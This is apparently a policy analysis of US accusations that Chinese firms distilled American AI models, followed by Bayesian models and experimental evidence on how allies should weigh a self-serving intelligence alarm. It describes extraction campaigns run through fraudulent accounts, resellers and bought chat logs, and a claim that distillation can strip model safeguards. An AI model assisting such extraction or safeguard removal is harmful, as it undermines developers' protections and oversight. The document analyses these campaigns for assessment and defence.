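Allies should write new tasks to test a released model, because its makers may have trained it on well-known ones. New tasks could settle a claim in the State Department's April 2026 cable that copies of American models match the originals on selected tests but not in overall performance. An ally could give a Chinese model and an American one the same new tasks and compare the results. It would need access to both, but in June 2026 Washington cut off foreigners' access to two of the strongest American models for more than two weeks.

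A rival's chips, power and buildings limit its AI work but don't show what that work is. Qian discusses China's electricity generation, which is about twice that of the United States and is often cited as an advantage in AI. But industry accounts for almost two thirds of Chinese consumption, and extra power does little for AI without advanced chips and memory, where China remains far behind. A partner that sees a photograph of a new data centre should therefore ask what chips are inside. Chips are also easier to hide than a power station, since a buyer can smuggle them in small lots or rent them in another country.

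During the Second World War, the British could look for the factories that a German atomic bomb would have needed. A government can likewise look for the data centres that large training runs need, but photographs won't reveal a better training method. To learn about methods, plans and unreleased models, it usually needs an intercept, an agent or a company's own records, and its partners may see none of these.

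Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. A data centre stands for years, but a test result can be outdated by the next model release. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how the Chinese company MiniMax, which was running a campaign to copy the outputs of Anthropic's models, redirected its effort within 24 hours of a new model's release. If, for example, there is a 15% chance each month that a new development overturns a finding about a rival's best model, the chance that the finding still holds after six months is only 38%. An intelligence service can easily spend that long collecting, analysing and declassifying it.

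### How far behind are Chinese models?

Public estimates of how far Chinese AI lags behind American AI compare released models. A researcher finds the date when an American model first reached a given score on a test, then counts the months until a Chinese model reached it. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Qian, the index consistently shows that Chinese models are nowhere close to catching up in general capability, and evaluations over the past year put them months behind.

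Other rankings made the gap look smaller. In June 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis placed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at about a fifth of the cost to run. In a web development ranking by Arena, another benchmarking organisation, GLM-5.2 came second to Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic had just switched off Fable 5 because of an American government order, so GLM-5.2 became the best available model in that ranking without having improved.

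None of these comparisons covers models that a company has kept to itself, so the public estimate of the lag can be wrong in either direction. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model that matches one an American company released seven months earlier. If the Chinese company held its model back for four months before release and the American company held its own back for one, the true lag was four months. If the American company waited four months and the Chinese company waited one, the true lag was ten months. American companies do hold models back. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* describes Anthropic's cybersecurity model Mythos as available only to participants in a programme called Project Glasswing.

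A lag measured in months can also stay the same while the difference in capability grows. If American progress doubles in speed, a seven-month lag represents twice as much progress as before. One ally could say China is "still seven months behind" while another says "the gap is widening", and both could be right.

### What Washington said about distillation

On 23 April 2026 the White House released a memo by its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Lawfare quotes the memo's claim that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios said these campaigns could also remove the models' safeguards.

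The State Department sent its cable to American diplomats the next day, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The Straits Times reports that the department also prepared a separate message for Beijing. The cable became public only because Reuters saw it. The published extracts contain assertions but no supporting records, though the governments that heard the warning may have received more.

The NSA, the FBI and CISA (the American cyber defence agency) issued their advisory on 8 September. They accused those three companies, as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of this. They also called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of how the companies develop AI.

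The agencies' most important claim for allies was that distillation improves Chinese military and cyberattack capabilities that could be used against the United States and its allies (Rozen and Vicens, 2026, *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology*). Reuters had reported on 31 July that Chinese military researchers were training domestic systems on the outputs of leading American models. That report gives some support to the claim that the military uses distillation, but it does not establish how much more capable the resulting systems are, which an ally would need to know to judge the danger.

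### How strong is the evidence?

There is good evidence that Chinese companies have distilled American models, and much of it comes from the American companies' own records. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed one campaign to Moonshot because information attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It attributed another to MiniMax because the timing of the requests matched the company's published product plans.

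The evidence also predates the political dispute of 2026. Just Security writes that in 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface. Helen Toner, a researcher on US-China competition in AI and a former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate in April 2026 that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies. Her written testimony discussed distillation as part of the wider competition over AI and intellectual property (Toner, 2026).

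DeepSeek has denied part of the accusation. Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* reports the company's earlier statement that its V3 model used naturally occurring data from the web and that it had not intentionally used synthetic data generated by OpenAI. The word "intentionally" allows for OpenAI model outputs that other people had posted online, so finding such text in DeepSeek's training data would not by itself prove that the company had run a campaign to extract it.

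Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax. That leaves about 3 million for DeepSeek and Moonshot together, although DeepSeek's name appeared in most of the headlines. These figures cover only Claude, so DeepSeek may have taken more from other companies' models.

Company records can also be incomplete or misleading. The agencies say that the Chinese companies use "transfer stations", resellers that disguise where a request comes from. This could lead an American company to blame the wrong customer. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) adds that foreign developers have bought logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. An American company would see nothing unusual in those accounts, so its records could understate the copying.

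The public evidence is weaker for the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model's initial training used 14.8 trillion tokens. Ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1 per cent of that. But a comparison by volume is unfair to the agencies, because a small amount of well-chosen data can matter a lot in the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason and carry out tasks. To test the claim, a partner would need to know how a model performed with and without the distilled data, a comparison that only the Chinese company could run properly.

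In the pages that accuse the companies, the agencies list American models and the skills allegedly copied from them, but print no request logs, account details or samples of copied text. They also don't explain why they think the Chinese government knew. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the later pages contain warning signs, such as accounts that run around the clock. These signs would help an AI company find a campaign on its own service, but they don't allow an ally to confirm who ran an earlier one.

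A partner should also avoid counting the same evidence several times. AI companies made the accusation in February, the White House and State Department in April, and three agencies in September. The agencies may have their own intelligence, but much of what they published could have come from the companies' logs. As with the mobile factories in Iraq, several official statements may rest on one source.

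### Checking the advisory's dates

A partner with no secret intelligence can check the advisory against public release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1, its reasoning model, in January 2025.

| American models on the list | Public release | In time for the first V3 and R1? | Within the agencies' period? |
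|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 if this means GPT-4o mini, April 2025 if GPT-4.1 mini | Possibly | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025, if this means GPT-4.1 nano | No | Yes |
| Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | February to May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Roughly |
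| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | Only on a loose reading of "mid-2025" |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Late September 2025 | No | No |

At most three of the 12 models were available before DeepSeek released the first versions of V3 and R1. One of the 12, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out well after DeepSeek is supposed to have copied it.

Later versions of DeepSeek's models explain part of the mismatch. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and released V3.1 in August and V3.2 by the end of the year. It could have trained V3.2 on data from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the agencies' period ends too early if they meant the whole V3 family, and if the period is right, their list includes a model that DeepSeek could not yet have used. The most likely explanation may be that someone merged records of several campaigns under one heading.

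The error doesn't show that DeepSeek did no distillation. Nor does it show that the agencies invented the accusation, since someone inventing it would probably have checked the dates. Suppose a partner begins 80% sure that the accusation against DeepSeek is well founded, and thinks an error like this would appear in 30% of well-founded advisories and 50% of poorly founded ones. The partner's confidence should then fall to 71%. The partner should have much less confidence in any conclusion that depends on when the copying happened.

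One such conclusion by the agencies is that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, points out that this figure had convinced markets that a leading model could be built cheaply. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024, so only data obtained by then is relevant. At that point, at least nine of the 12 listed models had not been publicly released. DeepSeek could still have copied GPT-4 or GPT-4o on a large scale, but the length of the list does not support that claim. DeepSeek had also said in the report that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

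The list of models that Moonshot allegedly distilled also contains small mistakes. It includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download, so Moonshot would not have needed to evade any restrictions to use it. It also counts one model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and under its nickname, "Nano Banana". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* repeats the resulting total of 18 models. A technical reviewer from an allied service could have caught these mistakes in an afternoon.

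The agencies' more serious accusation against Moonshot is that it used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, one of the most advanced Chinese models. A partner could check this against a few dates. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everyone between 12 June and 1 July. CyberScoop reports that in June Kratsios was already accusing Moonshot of distilling Fable 5. If that is right, the copying he described took place shortly before the shutdown. Anthropic's logs should show a burst of requests then, and the American agencies could show a partner those records without endangering an agent in China.

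### Who gains from the accusation?

American AI companies would benefit if allied governments and businesses avoided Chinese models. AFP reports in *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (The New Indian Express, 2026) that many companies prefer the Chinese models to more powerful but more expensive American ones. American businesses did not all have the same interest, though. In July, dozens of startups wrote to the Trump administration to argue against a broad ban on foreign models.

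The American government also wants its allies as customers. In June the State Department expanded Pax Silica, its project for an American-led group of countries that would supply one another with AI and chips. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed a related declaration. The official in charge, Jacob Helberg, called the push for homegrown AI infrastructure "backward and counterproductive". The department that warned governments about Chinese models in April was therefore soon telling them about the advantages of American ones.

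The timing also helped Washington in its dealings with Beijing. The April accusations came shortly before President Trump's visit to China, and the September advisory shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to the United States and a planned dialogue on AI safety. An accusation before a summit can strengthen a negotiating position, but it can also endanger the summit, so the timing is only weak evidence of motive.

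American officials drew different conclusions from the copying. On the day of the advisory, Help Net Security reports, CISA's acting director Nick Andersen warned that distillation campaigns "threaten to close the gap" with American companies. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us", according to *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast. The two statements are compatible, since China could close the gap without getting ahead. But Andersen was asking companies to tighten their defences, while Bessent was reassuring an audience in Dallas, so an ally that heard only Andersen would see more danger than an ally that heard only Bessent.

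### How China and the allies answered

China called the accusations baseless but defended distillation. The Commerce Ministry's statement of 9 September, translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), calls distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry said Washington was using its security agencies to protect private companies, and it promised countermeasures if the United States suppressed Chinese firms on this pretext. It did not say that any of the six companies had refrained from distilling American models.

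The ministry's complaint about double standards has some basis. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget. The South China Morning Post, cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that the American company Thinking Machines used other companies' models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot had published that model's weights, whereas the American agencies accuse Chinese companies of using resellers and disguised accounts to get around restrictions. The examples show that distillation is common, but not that the alleged methods are.

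No allied government appears to have publicly endorsed or disputed the cable or the advisory. Reuters and the Associated Press quoted Chinese officials in their reports on the two documents, but neither they nor AFP quoted anyone from an allied government. Allies may have answered in private. According to Dawn, many Western and some Asian governments had already banned their officials from using DeepSeek over data privacy, so those bans don't show agreement with the later accusation.

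No allied agency signed the advisory either, although NSA, CISA and FBI called for more information-sharing with "allied nations". This should lower a partner's confidence only a little, because the alleged victims are all American companies and most of the advice is for them, so Washington may not have asked anyone else to sign. Still, readers have no public sign that a second government examined the evidence.

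### A joint warning that names no rival

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies had issued a joint warning about AI, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), 11 weeks earlier, on 22 June. Six agency heads signed it, two from the United States and one from each other member. They thought the most advanced models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both cyberattack and cyberdefence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

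The statement names no country, company or model. It mentions "adversaries" who already use AI but doesn't estimate what they can do. It also doesn't specify what will happen within months, although some news reports took it to mean the public release of dangerous models. All five governments could sign such a general statement even if they disagreed about China. Their agreement makes the general warning more credible, but it is not evidence that a Chinese breakout is near.

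Officials were more specific in private. They told Axios, which does not name them, that the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the urgency, and that both countries had neared the frontier faster than intelligence agencies expected. Japan is an American ally, and Axios's example of its progress is Fugu Ultra, a Sakana AI system that switches between publicly available models, many of which other companies built. The officials seem to have been worried about dangerous capabilities spreading to many places, as well as about one rival's progress.

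The statement also calls for much less than a breakout warning would. It recommends that businesses install security updates faster, limit access to important systems and prepare for attacks, and it acknowledges that these measures are not new. A company that follows the advice is better protected even if the forecast is wrong, so it has little need to decide whether the forecast is right. But if members of a joint AI project lift a safety check because of a false alarm, they give up a protection they should have kept.

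### When allies cannot use the American models

Ten days before the Five Eyes statement of 22 June, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reports that the ban included foreigners living in the United States, and DW adds that it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for everyone. So when the heads of four allied agencies warned the public about frontier AI, their own citizens were barred from two of the most advanced models. Some of those agencies may have had special access, but researchers and companies in their countries could not test the models.

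Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure the model was aligned with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The government also asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, DW reports. The brief ban showed allies that Washington could end their access without notice.

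An ally that can't use the best American models can't measure for itself how far Chinese models trail them. It can download and test Chinese models with published weights, but for the comparison it may have to rely on scores published by the American companies or on an assessment from Washington.

The September advisory creates another difficulty for outside testers. The agencies suggest that American companies watch for accounts with unusually heavy, continuous use. Help Net Security explains that providers can then switch suspected copiers to a weaker model without telling them. An allied laboratory that ran thousands of tests through ordinary accounts could easily look like a copier. If it were switched, it would underestimate American capabilities and conclude that China was closer to matching them than it is. An ally that wants reliable measurements would need an agreement with the American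 companies so that they recognise its tests.

### Is China's progress overestimated?

Qian argues that American fears about Chinese AI go beyond what the measurements support. She describes six popular beliefs that people use to argue against slowing American AI development. Three concern AI's inputs (talent, electricity and data), and three concern its use (commercial products, freely available models and wide adoption). In her view, people combine these into an impression that China is winning, even though none of them shows that China's best models are more capable than America's.

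Talent is one of her examples. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. A few prominent researchers have returned from the United States to lead Chinese laboratories, which can look like the start of a larger movement. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as their American competitors, and their shortage of computing power leaves researchers less free to try new ideas. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

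Qian points out that Chinese and American laboratories train largely on the same internet, where only about 1.1% of the content is in Chinese. People who see data as a Chinese advantage are mainly thinking of the country's surveillance system. Large Chinese platforms keep outside companies from collecting their data, and Chinese companies have little reason to trade data with one another. Much of the recent progress has come from the later stages of training, which need specialised data. She cites an estimate that these stages used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and will use 55% by late 2026.

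Qian's evidence is public, so it can't rule out a secret programme. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, told Axios that it was quite possible the Chinese "have things privately that are really, really good". He thought it arrogant to assume that Americans must have the best models. This is a fair objection to treating a public ranking as a complete list of what exists. But Stamos was describing a possibility, and the quoted remarks include no evidence for it, so they would be just as reasonable if China had no such models.

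Qian's strongest argument is that China has too few advanced chips, which it would need even for a hidden lead. If the American agencies are right that distillation makes development faster and cheaper, the shortage may hold China back less than she suggests. But copying American models is mainly a way to follow them. Bessent's "never" goes too far, since a company can copy a model and then improve the copy with its own training, though it would need computing power to do so.

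The American accusations therefore count somewhat against a secret breakout by the six named companies. A company with a private model much better than GPT-5.5 would have little reason to extract billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, as the agencies say Z.AI had done by mid-2026. It might still do so because the data was cheap, or to improve a product it sells while keeping its best model secret. Reuters' report that Chinese military researchers also trained systems on American outputs also counts somewhat against a secret breakout. Neither the accusations nor the Reuters report covers a separate state laboratory that doesn't copy other developers' models.

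An ally that claimed China had secretly pulled ahead would have to explain why Chinese companies were still copying American models on such a large scale. It should also be able to tell its partners roughly where the secret laboratory got its chips, even if it could not name its source.

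## How far should partners discount a self-serving alarm?

A short calculation, using only illustrative figures, shows how much weight partners should give an alarm from an ally that gains if they believe it.

### From the alarm to a probability

Before they hear anything, the partners put the chance of a breakout at 10%. If there is a breakout, the sender's intelligence service finds evidence of it 80% of the time. If there is none, the service still mistakes something for evidence 5% of the time. The sender always raises the alarm when it believes it has evidence. When it has none, it raises the alarm anyway with probability m.

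If m is zero, the sender raises the alarm in 80% of cases with a breakout and 5% of cases without one. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 5, or 16. The starting odds of 1 to 9 become 16 to 9, so the chance of a breakout is 64%.

Now let m be 0.3, so the sender warns in 30% of the cases where its service finds nothing. When there is a breakout, the service misses it 20% of the time, so this adds 6 points to the chance of a warning, for a total of 86%. When there is no breakout, the service finds nothing 95% of the time, so the same practice adds 28.5 points to the 5% of honest mistakes, for a total of 33.5%. The ratio is now 86 to 33.5, or about 2.6. The odds of a breakout become 2.6 to 9, or a 22% chance.

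The sender's intelligence is as good as before, but it now invents most of its alarms. Out of 1,000 situations, 100 involve a breakout, and the sender raises 86 alarms in those. It raises about 302 in the other 900, of which 45 are honest mistakes and the rest are invented.

| m | Alarm if there is a breakout | Alarm if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the alarm | Belief after a supporting check with a ratio of 3 |
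|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 5% | 16 | 64% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 14.5% | 5.7 | 39% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 24% | 3.5 | 28% | 54% |
| 0.3 | 86% | 33.5% | 2.6 | 22% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 52.5% | 1.7 | 16% | 36% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% | 25% |

A small amount of dishonesty causes most of the drop in the partners' belief. Raising m from 0 to 0.1 lowers that belief by 25 points, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowers it by only 6.

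### When the discount changes the decision

The partners lose 3 if they lift the safety check because of a false alarm, and 7 if they ignore a true one. If the chance of a breakout is p, the expected loss is 3 × (1 − p) from lifting the check and 7 × p from ignoring the alarm. These are equal when p is 30%, so the partners should lift the check if p is higher than that.

At 64%, the expected loss is 1.1 from acting and 4.5 from ignoring the alarm, so partners should lift the check. At 22%, the expected loss is 2.3 from acting and 1.6 from ignoring the alarm, so they should keep the check. The change in m reverses the decision, which flips at an m of about 0.175. Partners can also disagree about the size of the losses. One that thinks an unchecked model is as dangerous as a rival's breakout would set both losses at 7 and act only above 50%.

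A partner with its own satellites might look for the unusual power use that a breakout would probably require. If it would find this in 75% of cases with a breakout and 25% of cases without one, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. That raises the chance of a breakout from 22% to 46%, and the partners should lift the check after all. If the partner finds nothing, the chance falls to 9%. Searching first reduces the expected loss per alarm from about 1.6 to 1.0, so it's worth waiting for the result if the delay adds a loss of less than 0.6.

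A positive result justifies acting for any m up to about 0.72. So partners who disagree about the sender's honesty can often agree on what to do once they have the result. But the ratio of 3 assumes that the partner decides where to look. If the sender chose the site because it already knew about the power use, finding it again would add little evidence.

### Several reports from one source

Suppose three allies raise the alarm, each with an m of 0.3. If they had independent evidence and decided separately whether to warn, the partners could multiply the three ratios to get about 17, which raises a 10% probability to 65%. If two of them are only repeating what the first one told them, the probability is still 22%. Counting the same report three times would lead the partners to lift a check they should keep. The Curveball case showed how easily several governments can base their conclusions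 on one informant.

An ally's agreement can make an alarm more credible if the ally has examined the same evidence and might have disagreed. If it would have rejected half of the false alarms and none of the true ones, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the probability that the alarm is true from 22% to 36%. The probability stays at 22% if the ally would have endorsed the alarm regardless of the evidence.

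Shared sources can also make reassurance look stronger than it is. In the first example, silence from an honest sender lowers the estimated chance of a breakout from 10% to 2.3%. Three independent silences would lower it to 0.1%, but if all three allies depend on the same satellite, the estimate should stay at 2.3%.

### Reports against the sender's interest

In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert found that a rational decision maker choosing among imperfect sources of advice can have good reason to seek out a biased one, even when neutral advice is no harder to get. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers 1998) applied this to foreign policy. A surprising recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to the harm a proposal would do when a neutral adviser's recommendation might not.

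The example shows why if its 80% and 5% each combine strong and weak evidence. When there is a breakout, the service finds strong evidence 40% of the time and weak evidence 40% of the time. When there is none, it finds strong evidence 1% of the time and weak evidence 4% of the time. A neutral sender reports both kinds, and its alarm raises the partners' belief to 64%. A member that wants to keep the safety check warns only when the evidence is strong. Its alarm is 40 times as likely when there is a breakout as when there is none, so it raises their belief to 82%.

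Calvert's argument also implies that decision makers who consult like-minded people aren't necessarily closed-minded. Suppose the loss is 6 from a false alarm and 4 from a missed breakout, so the partners should act only if the probability of a breakout is above 60%. Their expected loss is 0.35 if they rely on the neutral sender and 0.29 if they rely on the reluctant one, because the reluctant sender doesn't alert them on weak evidence. With the original losses of 3 and 7, the neutral sender is better for them.

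In this model, partners don't need to discount the reassurance they get from an alarmist's silence. Inventing alarms makes the sender silent less often, but by the same proportion whether or not there is a breakout. Its silence therefore lowers the estimated chance of a breakout to 2.3% for any value of m.

Silence from a member that wants to keep the check is much less reliable. Suppose the partners' belief starts at 50%, and this member withholds half the alarms it should give. If the member were honest, its silence would lower their belief to 17%, and they should keep the check. With half the alarms withheld, its silence lowers their belief only to 38%, and they should lift the check.

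All this depends on the partners being right about what the sender wants. A government that publicly favours caution may privately want its companies to get the contracts for a faster programme. Partners would then give its alarm too much weight, because they would think it was reluctant to speed up.

### Evidence that the rival has planted

An honest ally can pass on evidence that the rival invented. The rival might want to look stronger before a negotiation, or to frighten the project into skipping a safety check. Suppose it fools the sender's service often enough to raise the false alarm rate from 5% to 25%. Even with m at zero, an alarm then has a likelihood ratio of only 3.2 and raises belief to 26%, which is too low to justify acting.

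The rival may prefer to hide a real breakout. If its deception cuts the chance of detection from 80% to 40%, the sender's silence lowers the partners' estimate of the chance of a breakout to about 7% instead of 2%.

Inspecting the sender's files can expose an intercept the sender invented, but one the rival planted will look genuine. Checking with a second honest ally doesn't help either if the rival has deceived both. Partners learn more from evidence that is expensive to fake, such as large chip purchases or a data centre's electricity use over many months.

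### Do people discount correctly?

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003; journal version 2006), the economists Cai and Wang tested this with a simple version of Crawford and Sobel's model. The players were students, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, and they played for money. A computer showed the sender a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9), the sender sent the receiver a message about it, and the receiver chose a response from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most when their response matched the number, and both players knew the sender's bias. No two players played each other more than once, and everyone saw the true number after every round.

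The students communicated less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts. The correlation between the true number and the response fell from 0.88 at a bias of 0.5 to 0.62 at a bias of 2 and 0.21 at a bias of 4.

In theory, messages should carry no information at a bias of 4, and receivers should always choose 5. But the correlation between the number and the message was 0.39, so senders were more truthful than predicted. Receivers also trusted the messages more than predicted, with a correlation of 0.54 between message and response.

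| Message at a bias of 4 | Times sent | Average true number | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Receivers discounted the messages, but usually by too little. When they heard "9", they should have subtracted about 3.0 but subtracted 2.4 on average. Receivers also varied widely, with some believing every message and others simply subtracting 4.

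As a result, receivers earned 65.8 points a round, when they could have earned about 71.6 by ignoring every message. Senders earned 36.9 points instead of the predicted 29.5. Practice did not clearly help either. In a session of 31 rounds, receivers averaged 67.8 points in the first five and 61.6 in the last six.

Receivers' trust doesn't seem to come from deference to experts. When Cai and Wang gave senders a signal that was only 90% reliable, and told the receivers so, the results hardly changed. Lafky, Lai and Lim discuss an explanation based on how far ahead people think. In this account, the simplest senders tell the truth, slightly more strategic players respond to that, and so on. Few people reason through every step, so some of the initial honesty remains.

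Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar behaviour among Taiwanese players. In a survey of this research, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) call over-communication a persistent theme. They describe a market experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz in which sellers knew the quality of an asset and could make any claim about it. In theory, buyers should have ignored the claims, but many believed them and bid too much.

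This pattern doesn't always hold. Frechette (2017) presented experiments in which players conveyed less information than theory predicts when receivers could not verify messages, and more when receivers could.

Adding a second sender has had mixed results in experiments. *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) describes an experiment with two issues, in which receivers learned more from two senders than from one. How much they learned depended partly on whether a sender shared the receiver's interest on one of the issues. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with private information about their own preferences competed over a single issue. Both exaggerated, and did so more as the experiment went on. A receiver who hears two opposed allies therefore can't assume that the truth lies halfway between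 their reports.

People also read too little into silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a game in which senders with private information chose whether to disclose it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were correct on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information.

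The earlier example, in which a sender can hide images but not alter them, shows how much this mistake can matter. Suppose a member that wants to keep the check has an image 90% of the time, and its partners read nothing into silence, so they keep their estimate of the rival's closeness at 0.50. The member then hides every image above 0.50, and when it stays silent, the rival's actual closeness averages about 0.70. Partners who would lift the check if their estimate rose above 0.60 keep it, because they don't infer from the silence that the rival is likely to be closer.

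### Students and intelligence agencies

The students had an easier task than analysts judging an ally's warning. They knew the sender's exact bias, every number was equally likely, and they learned the truth within minutes. Analysts have to estimate the ally's motives and the chance of a rare event, and may never find out whether they were right. The receivers in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment were too trusting when they lacked repeated feedback, so agencies could easily make the same mistake.

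Other differences favour the agencies. Intelligence officers expect deception, several people review an important judgement, and some have access to the raw intelligence. Allies also deal with each other repeatedly, unlike Cai and Wang's players, so a sender has more reason to protect its reputation. But working with the same colleagues for decades could make officers trust them out of habit.

Partners can also honestly misunderstand each other, a problem that players who send only numbers hardly face. Blume, Lai and Lim describe a study by Weber and Camerer in which pairs of people had to identify office pictures from each other's descriptions. Each pair developed its own shorthand. One pair called a picture "Uday Rao" because someone in it looked like a professor of that name. When the researchers merged two pairs, the work slowed and did not regain its earlier speed in the ten remaining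 rounds. In a new joint AI project, a partner might mistake such confusion for exaggeration.

These experiments are therefore better evidence about the direction of people's mistakes than about their size. They give some reason to expect that a biased ally's claims will still contain information and that partners will discount them too little, but they do not provide a value of m for any government.

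### Disbelief and trust by habit

A partner that automatically dismisses an ally's alarms treats m as 1, and one that trusts the ally out of habit treats it as 0. In the example, the two mistakes increase expected loss by about the same amount. If m is really 0.3, a trusting partner lifts the check and raises its expected loss from 1.6 to 2.3. If m is really 0.1, a dismissive partner keeps the check and raises its expected loss from 1.8 to 2.7. Some of the governments that doubted the American warnings about Ukraine in 2022 suffered for being too dismissive.

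An alarm that carries no information leaves the partner's belief at 10%, so a partner that concludes "they would say that, so it must be false" has discounted the alarm too much.

An alarm should lower partners' estimate of a breakout below 10% only if the sender is more likely to warn when there is no breakout than when there is one. For example, an ally might hide a real breakout so that it could bargain with the rival alone, and invent others to distract its partners. If it warned in 30% of cases with a breakout and 50% of cases without one, its alarm would lower the chance of a breakout from 10% to about 6%. Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013), in *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, study a similar reversal in which voters sometimes like a candidate more after hearing something bad about him. They show that rational decision making can produce this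 effect in a model, although others have taken it as a sign of irrational loyalty.

### Why allies disagree about m

Partners who agree on every other figure can reach opposite decisions if one puts m at 0.1 and another puts it at 0.3. After the alarm, the first puts the chance of a breakout at 39% and the second at 22%. They can't settle their disagreement by examining the alarm alone, because m is the chance that the sender would have raised it even if it had found nothing.

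The partners' interests also affect their estimates of m. The sender will insist that m is zero. A member that wants to keep the safety check has a reason to call the sender unreliable, and one that hopes to sell chips to a faster project has a reason to vouch for the sender. Claims about m can therefore be cheap talk too.

The sender's past record can narrow the disagreement. Suppose the partners think m is equally likely to be 0 or 0.3, in which case an alarm raises their belief in a breakout to 32%. They review ten past occasions when there turned out to be no threat, and find that the sender raised an alarm on one of them. The probability of that record is 32% if m is 0 and 9% if m is 0.3, so the chance that m is 0 rises to 79%, and a new alarm would raise their belief to 45%. If the sender had raised three false alarms, a new alarm would raise it to only 23%.

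Partners learn most about a sender's honesty from periods when there was no threat. An honest sender would have warned of a real threat 80% of the time and one with an m of 0.3 would have done so 86% of the time, so a correct alarm barely distinguishes them. The American warning about Ukraine is therefore better evidence of the quality of American intelligence than of what Washington would have said without that intelligence. A false alarm is 6.7 times as likely from the less honest sender. Partners would need five or six quiet periods in which the sender rightly said nothing to offset one false alarm, and those periods are easy to forget.

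The record may also come from a different government, or from occasions when the sender had little to gain. Partners should try to separate false alarms that look careless from those that look invented. The impossible date in the American advisory on distillation, for example, looks careless, so it is a reason to raise the estimated rate of honest mistakes. That rate may not depend much on what the sender stands to gain, but m is likely to rise with the stakes, so a good record on small matters can mislead partners.

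## Which rules would draw honest reports from members of a joint AI project?

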